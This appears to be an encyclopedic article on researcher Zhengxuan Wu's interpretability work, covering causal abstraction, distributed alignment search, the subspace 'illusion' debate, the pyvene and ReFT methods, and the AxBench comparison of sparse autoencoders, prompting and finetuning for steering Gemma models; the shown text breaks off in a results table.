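# Zhengxuan Wu and AxBench: testing sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

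## Up to 2023: interventions as a test of what a network computes

Zhengxuan Wu is a researcher in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and joint first author of AxBench, a January 2025 benchmark that compares the field's methods with simple alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that a written prompt steered the output of two of Google's Gemma language models better than any method that acts on a model's internals. It also found that sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had seen as promising, did worse than simpler methods at both steering and detecting concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes part of that result.

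Wu earned a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from Case Western Reserve University and a master's in computer science from the University of Pennsylvania. From 2017 to 2022, Wu worked on software for managing data centres at VMware, a cloud-computing company. While still at VMware, Wu began a master's in symbolic systems at Stanford in 2020, followed by a PhD in computer science there from 2022 to 2026 under Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts. Wu became a research fellow at Transluce in 2025, working on ways to trace circuits in language models, and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. On a homepage from January 2025, Wu expressed an interest in "understanding language models and, thus, controlling them". Wu's papers up to 2023 are mostly about understanding them.

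### Representations, directions and features

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's representation or hidden state. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the previous layer, and the model makes its prediction from the last layer's vectors. Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that Wu studied in 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each representation.

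One of those numbers alone rarely has a meaning people can interpret. Much of the field therefore assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network encodes a concept as a direction in the space of representations, or as a small subspace spanned by several directions. If this is true, one can measure a concept by projecting a representation onto its direction, and strengthen the concept by adding more of that direction while the model runs. Adding a direction is the most common form of steering. It changes the representation h to h + αw, where w is the direction and α sets the strength. Any such change to a representation during a run is called an intervention.

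A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find such directions without anyone having to decide beforehand what to look for. Its encoder turns a representation into a much longer list of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the representation by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept. Training doesn't name the features, so a language model writes a short description of each one afterwards, and anyone who wants to steer with an SAE has to pick a feature by that description.

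### Swapping parts between inputs

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's representations. It can succeed on information that plays no part in the output, so its success does not show that the model uses that information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) raised this objection against probing in general in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Their alternative starts from the interchange intervention, in which researchers run the model on two inputs, a base and a source. They replace part of the internal state in the base run with the same part from the source run, then let the base run finish. If that part carries the variable the researchers have in mind, the output should change as they would expect from a change in that variable.

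Causal abstraction uses this kind of swap to define when a network implements an algorithm. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables, match each variable to a part of the network, and carry out the same swap in both. Under that matching, the network implements the algorithm if the two outputs agree after every swap. The share of swaps after which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which Wu also co-wrote, developed the idea into a general theory that also covers SAEs and steering. It starts from the fact that people can already see all of a network's weights and activations but cannot follow them. They therefore need a way to tell whether a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network or just a plausible story about it.

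Correct answers do not show which algorithm a network uses. The 2021 paper describes a toy network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden values, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ represents the first input and h₂ the second. An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input, (0, 1), but replaces h₁ with its value from a source input, (1, 0). Under the hypothesis, both inputs now count as 1, so the output should be "true". But the network adds 0.45 to 0.5, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

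Geiger and colleagues used such failures as a training signal. In interchange intervention training, the algorithm's output after a swap serves as the right answer, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to bring its output after the matching swap closer to that answer. In the toy case, a single update on one failing pair made the network's output match the algorithm's on all 32 swaps.

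A harder test used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit pointed to one of the other three, which the network had to name. The training set left certain digits out of certain positions. With standard training, an image network scored 99.10% on the training data and 0% on the test data. Interchange intervention training raised the test score to 93.93% and the interchange intervention accuracy on test data from 20.60% to 94.85%.

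However, simply pasting quadrants from one grid into another to make extra training examples scored 90.90%. The method also needed a hint that the four positions hold the same type of variable and can trade values; without it, the test score was 0.09%. A third task, judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, provides a better argument for the method. Extra training examples also produced nearly perfect answers on this task, but the interchange intervention accuracy stayed very low, so the network had learned the right behaviour without learning the algorithm. Other researchers have since used the technique; *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to data from patients with type 1 diabetes.

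### Predicting what a classifier would have done

The ideal way to measure how much the remarks about service in a restaurant review affect a classifier's star rating would be to compare the review with one by the same diner about the same meal, with only the service different. No such review exists, so Wu and seven co-authors built a substitute, *CEBaB* (2022). They took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and had people rewrite them to change the verdict on food, service, ambiance or noise, which gave a total of 15,089 texts. Comparing a classifier's outputs on an original and its rewrite gives an estimate of the concept's true effect, which can be used to score any explanation method. *CEBaB* reported "starkly negative results" for the methods that existed then.

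Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, answered with a second network, the proxy. It learns to imitate the classifier on ordinary reviews and to predict what the classifier would output if one concept changed. In one version, the proxy receives the change as a special token at the end of the review. The other version uses interchange intervention training, which reserves a slice of the hidden representation for each concept (192 numbers in the language model BERT). To change the service to bad, for example, it overwrites the service slice with the one from another review in which the service was bad. Since the proxy gets no other information about the change, it has to store the relevant information about service in that slice.

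The error is the distance between the real and predicted changes in the classifier's output scores. For a BERT classifier, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74, while both proxies, trained on the human rewrites, had an error of 0.45. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the rewrites with existing reviews that happened to differ in one concept, which are much cheaper to get. The version with the special token then had an error of 0.63. The earlier methods were not trained on rewrites, but this probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because an older method called S-Learner improved only from 0.74 to 0.73 when given the same rewrites.

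The comparison with GPT-3 was much closer. Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to rewrite the review and ran the classifier on the result. For a GPT-2 classifier, this gave an error of 0.43, against 0.41 for the hidden-state proxy. For an LSTM, an older type of network, prompting had the lower error, 0.49 against 0.54. So more than two years before AxBench, prompting was already competitive with a method designed to work on representations. Unlike prompting, though, the proxies could replace the original classifiers, because they classified about as well. The hidden-state proxy of the GPT-2 classifier predicted its own behaviour with an error of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for the original's behaviour.

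### From neurons to directions

These experiments matched each variable to a fixed block of neurons, chosen by hand. If concepts are directions, that is the wrong unit, since a direction usually runs across many neurons and one neuron can take part in several concepts. The remedy is to swap a subspace. *ReFT* (2024), a later paper by Wu and others, has the formula in compact form:

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

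Here b is the base representation and s is the source representation. The rows of the matrix R are the directions to swap, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Rs and Rb are the positions of the two representations along those directions, and Rᵀ turns the difference Rs − Rb back into a full-size vector.

If b = (1, 2, 3), s = (4, 9, 9) and R = [1, 0, 0], then Rs = 4 and Rb = 1. Rᵀ turns the difference, 3, into (3, 0, 0), and adding this to b gives (4, 2, 3). The first number now comes from the source, s, and the other two are unchanged. This R picks out a single neuron. With R = [0.6, 0.8, 0], the direction spans two neurons, and the result is (5.44, 7.92, 3). Neither 5.44 nor 7.92 occurs in s, but the new vector has the source's value, 9.6, along the chosen direction, and b's components at right angles to that direction are unchanged.

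Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to find R, called distributed alignment search (DAS), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS freezes the network and trains only the directions, by gradient descent, until swaps along them have the effects the algorithm predicts. They tested it on a small network that had learned to answer "true" when the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, as in (A, A, B, B) or (A, B, C, D). DAS found directions for the two equality judgements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, compared with 60% for the best match found by searching through blocks of neurons.

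A second network, a BERT model that predicted whether one sentence follows from another, also gave 100%, for a variable that seemed to record whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But the researchers could split this variable almost perfectly into two parts that each stored the identity of one word. The network had stored both words but had not yet computed the relation between them. The same split failed in the equality network, so the relation itself did seem to be present there. A perfect score can therefore still leave open what information the directions hold.

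### Price tags in Alpaca

The one manual step left in DAS was choosing how many dimensions each variable gets, which could in principle take 1,024 separate runs for a representation of 1,024 numbers. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed this step with Boundless DAS and applied the method to Alpaca, an off-the-shelf instruction-following model.

Boundless DAS first rotates the representation with a learned matrix, so that each new coordinate is a direction in the old space. It then places two boundaries along the list of coordinates. Coordinates between the boundaries take their values from the source, and the rest keep the values of the base. Gradient descent cannot move a hard boundary, because a tiny shift changes nothing, so the method starts with blurred ones. Coordinate k takes a share of the source's value equal to

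sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β)

where b₁ and b₂ are the boundaries and the sigmoid is a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The share is close to 1 well inside the boundaries and close to 0 well outside. During training β falls from 50 to 0.1, which sharpens the edges, and for the final test the method rounds every share to 0 or 1. For Alpaca the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. The model's own weights never change.

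Alpaca's task was to say whether an amount lay between two prices, answering yes if it did and no otherwise. If the prices were $1.30 and $8.55, for example, the correct answer was yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, and looked for the algorithms' variables at seven of Alpaca's layers. The table shows each algorithm's best accuracy at any layer and token, from the best of three training runs, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

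| Algorithm | What the swapped part should carry | Best interchange intervention accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | that, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the pair of prices | 0.72 | 0.60 |

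In one swap, for example, the base input has limits of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, so the answer is no. The source input has limits of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50, which is above its lower limit. Under the left-boundary algorithm, copying "above the lower limit" from the source into the base should change the base's answer to yes, because 1.50 is also below the base's upper limit of 7.50. Alpaca's answers matched such predictions in up to 90% of cases.

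The first two algorithms are clearly ahead, and they are compatible, since the first is the second with one variable left out. The variables for the boundary checks were complete around layer 10, at a token shortly after the amount, and appeared again later in the final token, from which Alpaca produces its answer. Each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the representation.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the same directions worked in other settings. They trained the rotation for the left boundary on prompts with limits of 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it without retraining on limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 on the original limits and 0.95 on the new ones. For the two-boundary algorithm, accuracy was 0.83 when they put irrelevant sentences, such as "Fish run deep-sea detective agencies", in front of the prompt. It was also 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead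 of yes or no, and the fit got worse only in the top layers at the last token, where the model produces the specific answer word. Accuracy was 0.71 even on examples that Alpaca answered wrongly, so the model may well run the same checks there and narrowly miss the right output.

These transfer tests are probably stronger evidence than the main scores, because a search this flexible can find structure in noise. The 2023 DAS paper had shown that in a random network with a large enough hidden layer, DAS can find directions that raise the interchange intervention accuracy above chance. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA model of the same size as Alpaca but with random weights, which cannot do the task. At some tokens the accuracy still reached 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer and not far below the two losing algorithms in the table. The method had found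 directions that push the output towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the input, and it could find others that push towards "dog" and "give". On every transfer test, the random model's score dropped to 0%.

So there is good evidence, though not proof, that Alpaca computes something very like two boundary checks on this task and uses the results. Wu and colleagues note that an accuracy of 100% would show that the description is correct, though perhaps not the only correct one, and a model that errs on 15% of the inputs is unlikely to match an algorithm that never errs. A low score wouldn't have proved much either, since the method can miss a variable that the network encodes in a strongly non-linear way. The result also doesn't explain how Alpaca compares two numbers, or show what the model does on unrelated tasks such as writing a poem.

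Wu and colleagues also chose the price check as a last resort. They had tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several open models of the time, and mostly struggled to find a problem that had an intermediate step and that the models could solve. They kept the two prices 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. And they had to write the four candidate algorithms themselves. Nobody has such an algorithm for most of what a language model does, which is a large part of the appeal of SAEs, because they need no hypothesis at the start.

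## 2024: the pyvene library, a dispute over subspace tests, and ReFT

DAS looks for directions that, when swapped, change a model's output as an algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a direction can pass this test even if the model doesn't use it on ordinary inputs. Wu and several co-authors replied in January 2024. Later that year they used trained directions for finetuning, where the objection matters much less.

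### How a swap can mislead

The smallest example in the paper is a network that copies its input. For an input x, it computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call h₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

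Suppose the base input is 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, R = [0.71, 0.71, 0], also gives an output of 5. The two inputs differ along this direction because their h₁ values differ, and the swap spreads that difference over h₁ and h₂. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changed because h₂, which is 0 for every real input, became 2, while h₃, which normally determines the output, stayed at 1.

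Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands over some milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The model correctly adds "Mary", and earlier research had worked out roughly how. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which move information between tokens, detect whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. Each layer also has an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

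This MLP computes 3,072 numbers, and a matrix then compresses them into the 768 numbers of a representation. At least 2,304 dimensions are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them never reach the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among the 3,072 numbers that seemed to carry the position of the names. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, in log-odds. A 100% reduction would make the two names equally likely.

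| What they swapped | In the layer 8 MLP | In the representation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping all the numbers at once slightly raised the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect probably depends more on the MLP's position than on what it has learned. They expected to find such directions in any MLP between two parts of a model that communicate without going through it.

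The direction in the representation after layer 8 held up much better. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommended using DAS on the representations passed between layers, called the residual stream, where no signal at that token can bypass a swap. They also recommended checking a direction in ways other than measuring its effect on the output. Wu's Alpaca experiment had used the residual stream, so the criticism applies less to it than to searches inside MLPs.

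### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the test would also rule out explanations that everyone accepts, and that the cases found in GPT-2 came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

To show that the test rejects good explanations, Wu and colleagues applied it to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the right answer in the copying network. Only the sum 2h₂ + h₃ reaches the output, so part of the h₃ direction is disconnected, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculated that, with the inputs 1 and 5, a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would also count as an illusion under the test.

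But the swap formula needs directions of length 1, and the vector in this calculation has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, the vector is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the swap gives the full 5, so the supposed illusion disappears. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales such vectors, but they wrongly state in a footnote that rescaling would make the illusion larger.

The test still doesn't work in this network, because the "illusory" direction between h₁ and h₂ passes it as well. Only one direction affects the output, and both candidate directions reduce to it once their disconnected parts are removed. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction in the copying network artificial, because a rotation of the hidden values makes the illusory direction look like the natural one. They base their argument on GPT-2, where the same test gave very different results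 for the MLP and the residual stream.

The reply's criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The swap in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues measure success by this percentage, called interchange intervention accuracy, and interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. A researcher using their measure would therefore not have been misled.

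They also objected to the log-odds measure, because it can come close to 100% without changing any answer. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 50.5% and a swap lowers this to 50.25%, the log-odds fall by half. GPT-2's average preference for the correct name is much stronger than in that example, though, at about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would lower it to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also pointed out that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so three swaps of this size could together change the answer.

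Wu and colleagues then repeated the search at more locations. DAS reached an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, similar to the earlier results. Within layer 8, accuracy was 11% at the input, 48% in the combined output of the attention heads and 69% at the end of the layer, so the signal seems to come mostly from the heads. Each head alone gave 0%. Two heads that earlier work had singled out reached less than 20% together, which suggests that the position of the names is distributed over many heads. Both teams agree that the MLP carries hardly any of this information.

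Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts. They trained a direction on a single pair of facts, for instance to make the larger GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction only has to encode "give the source's answer", and that anything trained on one example is likely to overfit. The objection is fair for this experiment, but it does not explain the result with Mary and John, where the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences.

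Makelov, Lange and colleagues kept the word "illusion" in the conference version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), but wrote that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, the main author of the original DAS paper and a co-author of the reply, also co-wrote this version.

Wu and colleagues also conceded that directions of this kind will be common in MLPs, and they called the work of Makelov and colleagues "extremely valuable". They accepted, as in Wu's paper on Alpaca, that a successful swap does not single out one explanation. The copying network can be described as computing x − x + x, with the disputed direction supplying the first x, and they expect complex models to have several descriptions that fit equally well. They regard the unfamiliar ones as discoveries about the network. But Makelov and colleagues' warning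 still holds when the aim is to find out which route a model normally uses, because a good swap score alone can't show that.

### pyvene: a general tool for interventions

Interchange interventions, also called activation patching, have remained popular. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hidden interaction effects in the method, describes it as the primary tool of mechanistic interpretability. In early 2024, however, much of the code for such experiments was written for one project at a time and was hard to reuse.

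Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) presented *pyvene*, a free Python library for running interventions on many types of neural network. The user picks a model, a layer, a component of that layer (such as the MLP's output) and a type of intervention. When running the model, the user also gives the inputs and the token positions, and can restrict the change to certain dimensions. The library saves these settings in a file so other researchers can load the same intervention.

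In one example, an interchange intervention runs GPT-2 on the base input "The capital of Spain is" and replaces the values at "Spain" with those at "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is". Other interventions add a vector, set values to zero, or just record them for training a probe. The library can add a vector at every step while a model generates text, which is enough for simple steering. Wu and colleagues steered a small story-writing model this way, adding the vector for "happy" or "sad" at every layer as it continued "Once upon a time there was a".

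Users can also combine interventions. For the same base input, Wu and colleagues took the representation of "language" from "The language of Spain is" and that of "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and put both into the base run at once. "Italian" was then among GPT-2's five most likely next words, although it is not the correct completion of either source sentence.

All these interventions are fixed in advance, but pyvene also has trainable ones, including DAS and Boundless DAS. For instance, to find a direction for the capital city, a user specifies a one-dimensional swap in layer 8 and sets "Rome" as the right answer for the Spanish prompt after the swap. If the user also unfreezes GPT-2's weights, the same code can run interchange intervention training.

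In a demonstration on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Wu and colleagues compared DAS with probes on sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe could predict the pronoun's gender with 100% accuracy from almost every layer and position they tested. DAS found far fewer places where a swap changed the pronoun, which supports the 2021 objection to probes. The main drawback of pyvene's flexibility was reduced speed, and Wu and colleagues left the problem of large models that need several GPUs for later work.

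The companion library, pyreft, builds on pyvene's trainable interventions but uses them to finetune models. The user again chooses the layers, the token positions and the form of the intervention, then trains it on ordinary prompts paired with the desired answers, without a source input or an algorithm to test.

### From swapping a value to learning one

The method behind pyreft is representation finetuning, or ReFT, and its main version is LoReFT. *ReFT* derives LoReFT from the subspace swap, b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), where Rs is the value that the source input supplies. LoReFT has no source, so it learns to compute a suitable value from the representation itself. With h for the representation, the formula becomes

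h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here b is a learned constant rather than the base representation, and W is a learned matrix of the same size as R. If h = (1, 2, 3), R = [1, 0, 0] and Wh + b = 5, then the current value, Rh, is 1 and the difference is 4. Adding (4, 0, 0) to h gives (5, 2, 3), so LoReFT has set the value along the chosen direction to 5 and left the other values unchanged.

The learned value can change with the input. If W = [0, 1, 1] and b = 0, the value is 5 for (1, 2, 3) but 7 for (1, 4, 3). Ordinary vector steering adds the same amount every time. A full LoReFT usually works with several directions at once and in several layers. Training adjusts R, W and b to make the desired answers more likely, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

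A simpler version, DiReFT, drops the subtraction and no longer requires the directions to be at right angles:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

If W₂ = [1, 0, 0] and the learned value is again 5, the result is (6, 2, 3), because DiReFT adds 5 to the first entry, while LoReFT sets that entry to 5. This difference makes DiReFT quicker to train.

LoRA, the standard method for comparison, changes the weights instead. It adds the product of two small trained matrices to a large weight matrix, which affects every token the model processes. After training, users can merge the change into the original weights, so the model runs as fast as before. ReFT's interventions stay separate and add a little computation, but this doesn't grow with the prompt's length because Wu and the other researchers applied them only to a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt.

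For finetuning, it also doesn't matter much whether a direction belongs to a pathway the model normally uses. *ReFT* leaves open whether the trained interventions strengthen existing pathways or create new ones. Makelov and colleagues took a similar view of methods for editing facts in a model. They held that activating a dormant pathway isn't a fault if the aim is to alter the model, and is misleading only if someone concludes that the model stored the fact there.

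### LoReFT and LoRA in 2024

The experiments covered four kinds of task. Eight commonsense tests used multiple-choice questions. Four arithmetic tests required worked solutions but were graded only on the final answer. For instruction-following, GPT-4 judged how often a model's response was better than that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The experiments on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, used two much smaller models, with 125 million and 350 million parameters. The last column shows how many times more parameters LoRA trained than LoReFT.

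| Task | Model | LoReFT | DiReFT | LoRA | LoRA's parameters relative to LoReFT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA 7B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 74.7 | 27 times |
| Commonsense | LLaMA 13B | 83.3 | 82.2 | 80.5 | 27 times |
| Commonsense | Llama-2 7B | 81.8 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 27 times |
| Commonsense | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 27 times |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA 7B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 46.9 | 27 times |
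| Arithmetic | LLaMA 13B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 27 times |
| Instruction-following | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 | 32 times |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 16 times |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 16 times |

The paper's headline claim is that LoReFT needs 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The figure of 15 comes from GLUE, and the figure of 65 comes from a half-size LoReFT that still won 84.1% of comparisons on the instruction-following task. A full-size LoReFT trained for 18 minutes on one GPU with only 1,000 examples won 81.9%, slightly more than LoRA trained on the whole dataset of about 64,000.

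LoReFT's lead was clearest on commonsense questions, though it had a smaller lead over DoRA, a refinement of LoRA that scored 85.2 on Llama-3 8B. LoReFT roughly matched LoRA on GLUE, a language understanding benchmark, but the paper lists language understanding among the areas where LoReFT set a new best result, along with commonsense and instruction-following.

LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic with both models. The gap was largest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where LoReFT scored 26.0 and LoRA 37.5 with the 7-billion-parameter model. Poor settings probably don't explain the gap, because Wu and the other researchers chose LoReFT's settings using problems from GSM8K's training set. They suggested that an intervention on the prompt loses influence as the model writes a long solution, and that the task is harder. Length can't be the whole reason, because LoReFT did well on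 instruction-following, which also involves long answers.

The LoRA scores came from earlier papers, so the two methods were not tuned the same way. This probably didn't favour LoReFT, because the researchers chose its settings without looking at the test questions. They complained that many finetuning papers use the test questions to choose settings.

### Later comparisons

These results are from 2024 and used models that are now old, and a 2025 comparison was less favourable to LoReFT. In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) trained a chat version of Llama-2 7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. After 20 rounds of training, LoRA answered 85.05% correctly and LoReFT 83.36%, a difference of about 55 questions out of 3,270. LoReFT took 2 hours and 19 minutes to train, and LoRA took 6 hours and 52 minutes. But this LoReFT was very small, with four directions in a single layer, so the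 result is weak evidence about how a larger one would perform. In the 2024 experiments on Llama-2 7B, LoReFT scored 71.1 on BoolQ and LoRA scored 69.8, after training on a mixture of tasks.

Hill's main proposal was to use LoRA first and then LoReFT. Three rounds of each gave 85.17% in 1 hour and 23 minutes, and 20 rounds of each gave 85.47%. Hill presents this as strong evidence that the methods complement each other, but 85.17% is only about four questions better than LoRA alone. Hill also didn't report LoRA alone after three rounds, so one can't tell how much LoReFT added to the shorter run.

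ReFT's practice of changing only a few prompt tokens has also carried over to steering. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that act on only four prompt tokens, and these vectors scored higher than LoReFT on AxBench. They also did less damage to the model's other abilities. On a shortened version of GSM8K, Google's Gemma-2 9B solved 93% of the problems without steering, 68.4% with a vector on four prompt tokens and 8.6% with a vector on every token. On this test's long prompts, of around 1,000 tokens, the two Gemma models had lower steering scores with four-token vectors than with vectors on every token, but the larger Qwen2.5-32B had higher scores with four-token vectors.

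## January 2025: what AxBench tested and found

By late 2024, people could steer a language model by prompting it, finetuning its weights, or changing its representations with an SAE feature or a trained vector. Wu and colleagues built AxBench because no common test covered all of these methods. Many papers showed only a few striking examples. The best-known example was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one SAE feature.

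Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues had made the same complaint in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* in November 2024 and run their own comparison. They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", which leave room for almost any topic. They strengthened a feature and checked whether its topic appeared and whether the text still made sense. The interventions often made the text less coherent, and simply asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. SAEs also did worse than the logit lens, a much simpler method that uses the model's own output matrix to translate representations into words. Bhalla and colleagues thought wrong feature labels were a likely reason.

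AxBench is larger and harder, with hundreds of concepts for each layer it tests and instructions that are usually unrelated to the concept.

### Concepts and examples

Wu and colleagues ran every test at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with a separate list of 500 concepts for each of the four layers. The concepts are automatically generated labels for features in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, publishes the labels. Because the concepts come from these labels, the SAE always has a feature for each concept, at least if the label is right.

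Each concept has 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions while working the concept in. Wu and colleagues told it to avoid copying words from the concept's description, and to include the concept even if the answer became a little incoherent. They put the cost of generating such data at less than one cent per concept.

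The detection test adds hard negatives, which are absent from the training data. These texts contain a word related to the concept but use it in another sense. If the concept is finance, a hard negative might mention the bank of a river. Each method scores every token, and the highest token score counts as the score of the whole text. The result is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

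### The methods

DiffMean needs no training. It computes a vector w by subtracting the average representation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. It detects the concept by projecting each representation onto w, and steers by adding a multiple of w. The linear probe also produces one direction, but learns it by gradient descent, as the weights of a classifier that separates the two groups.

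The SAE method uses the feature whose label supplied the concept. That feature's activation is the detector, and its decoder direction is the steering vector. A variant, SAE-A, ignores that feature label and picks the feature from the same SAE with the highest AUROC on the labelled examples, so it uses the same labelled data as DiffMean.

ReFT-r1 is a new method that Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. It cuts LoReFT down to a single direction and trains that direction to detect and steer at once. The activation of a token with representation h is

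a = max(0, h · w)

During training, the method averages the k largest activations in the text and adds w times that average to every representation. If k is 2 and the activations are 6, 4, 0.5 and 0, it adds 5w. Training then makes the example answers more likely and penalises activations outside the top k, here the 0.5. The direction therefore has to be useful for writing about the concept while producing low activations on most tokens.

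For prompting, GPT-4o-mini gets only the concept's description and writes an instruction telling Gemma to include related content, even where it seems out of place. AxBench puts this text before the user's instruction. For detection, GPT-4o-mini reads the text and rates how clearly the concept is present, so this baseline doesn't use Gemma's representations.

Wu and colleagues tested LoRA and LoReFT only on steering. They also included two older methods that need little supervision. PCA takes the direction along which the positive examples vary most, and linear artificial tomography (LAT) does the same with differences between pairs of representations.

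### Scoring a steered answer

For each concept, Wu and colleagues took ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots, and let the steered model write up to 128 tokens in reply. GPT-4o-mini then gave each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: for how clearly it expresses the concept, for how well it relates to the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A reply with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 gets

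3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5

and a reply with a 0 on any rating gets 0. An ordinary average would still give 1.33 to a reply rated 0, 2 and 2.

The difference matters because steering can easily fail in two ways. Suppose the concept is rivers and the instruction asks for a bread recipe. The model writes a good recipe that doesn't mention rivers if the steering is too weak, and repeats "river" until the text ends if it is too strong. Both replies score 0. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 steering factors between 0.2 and 5. For each concept, they chose the factor that did best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. This leaves about 2,500 scored replies for each method at each layer.

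The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | What it uses for each concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | training examples | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | training examples | not tested | 0.615 |
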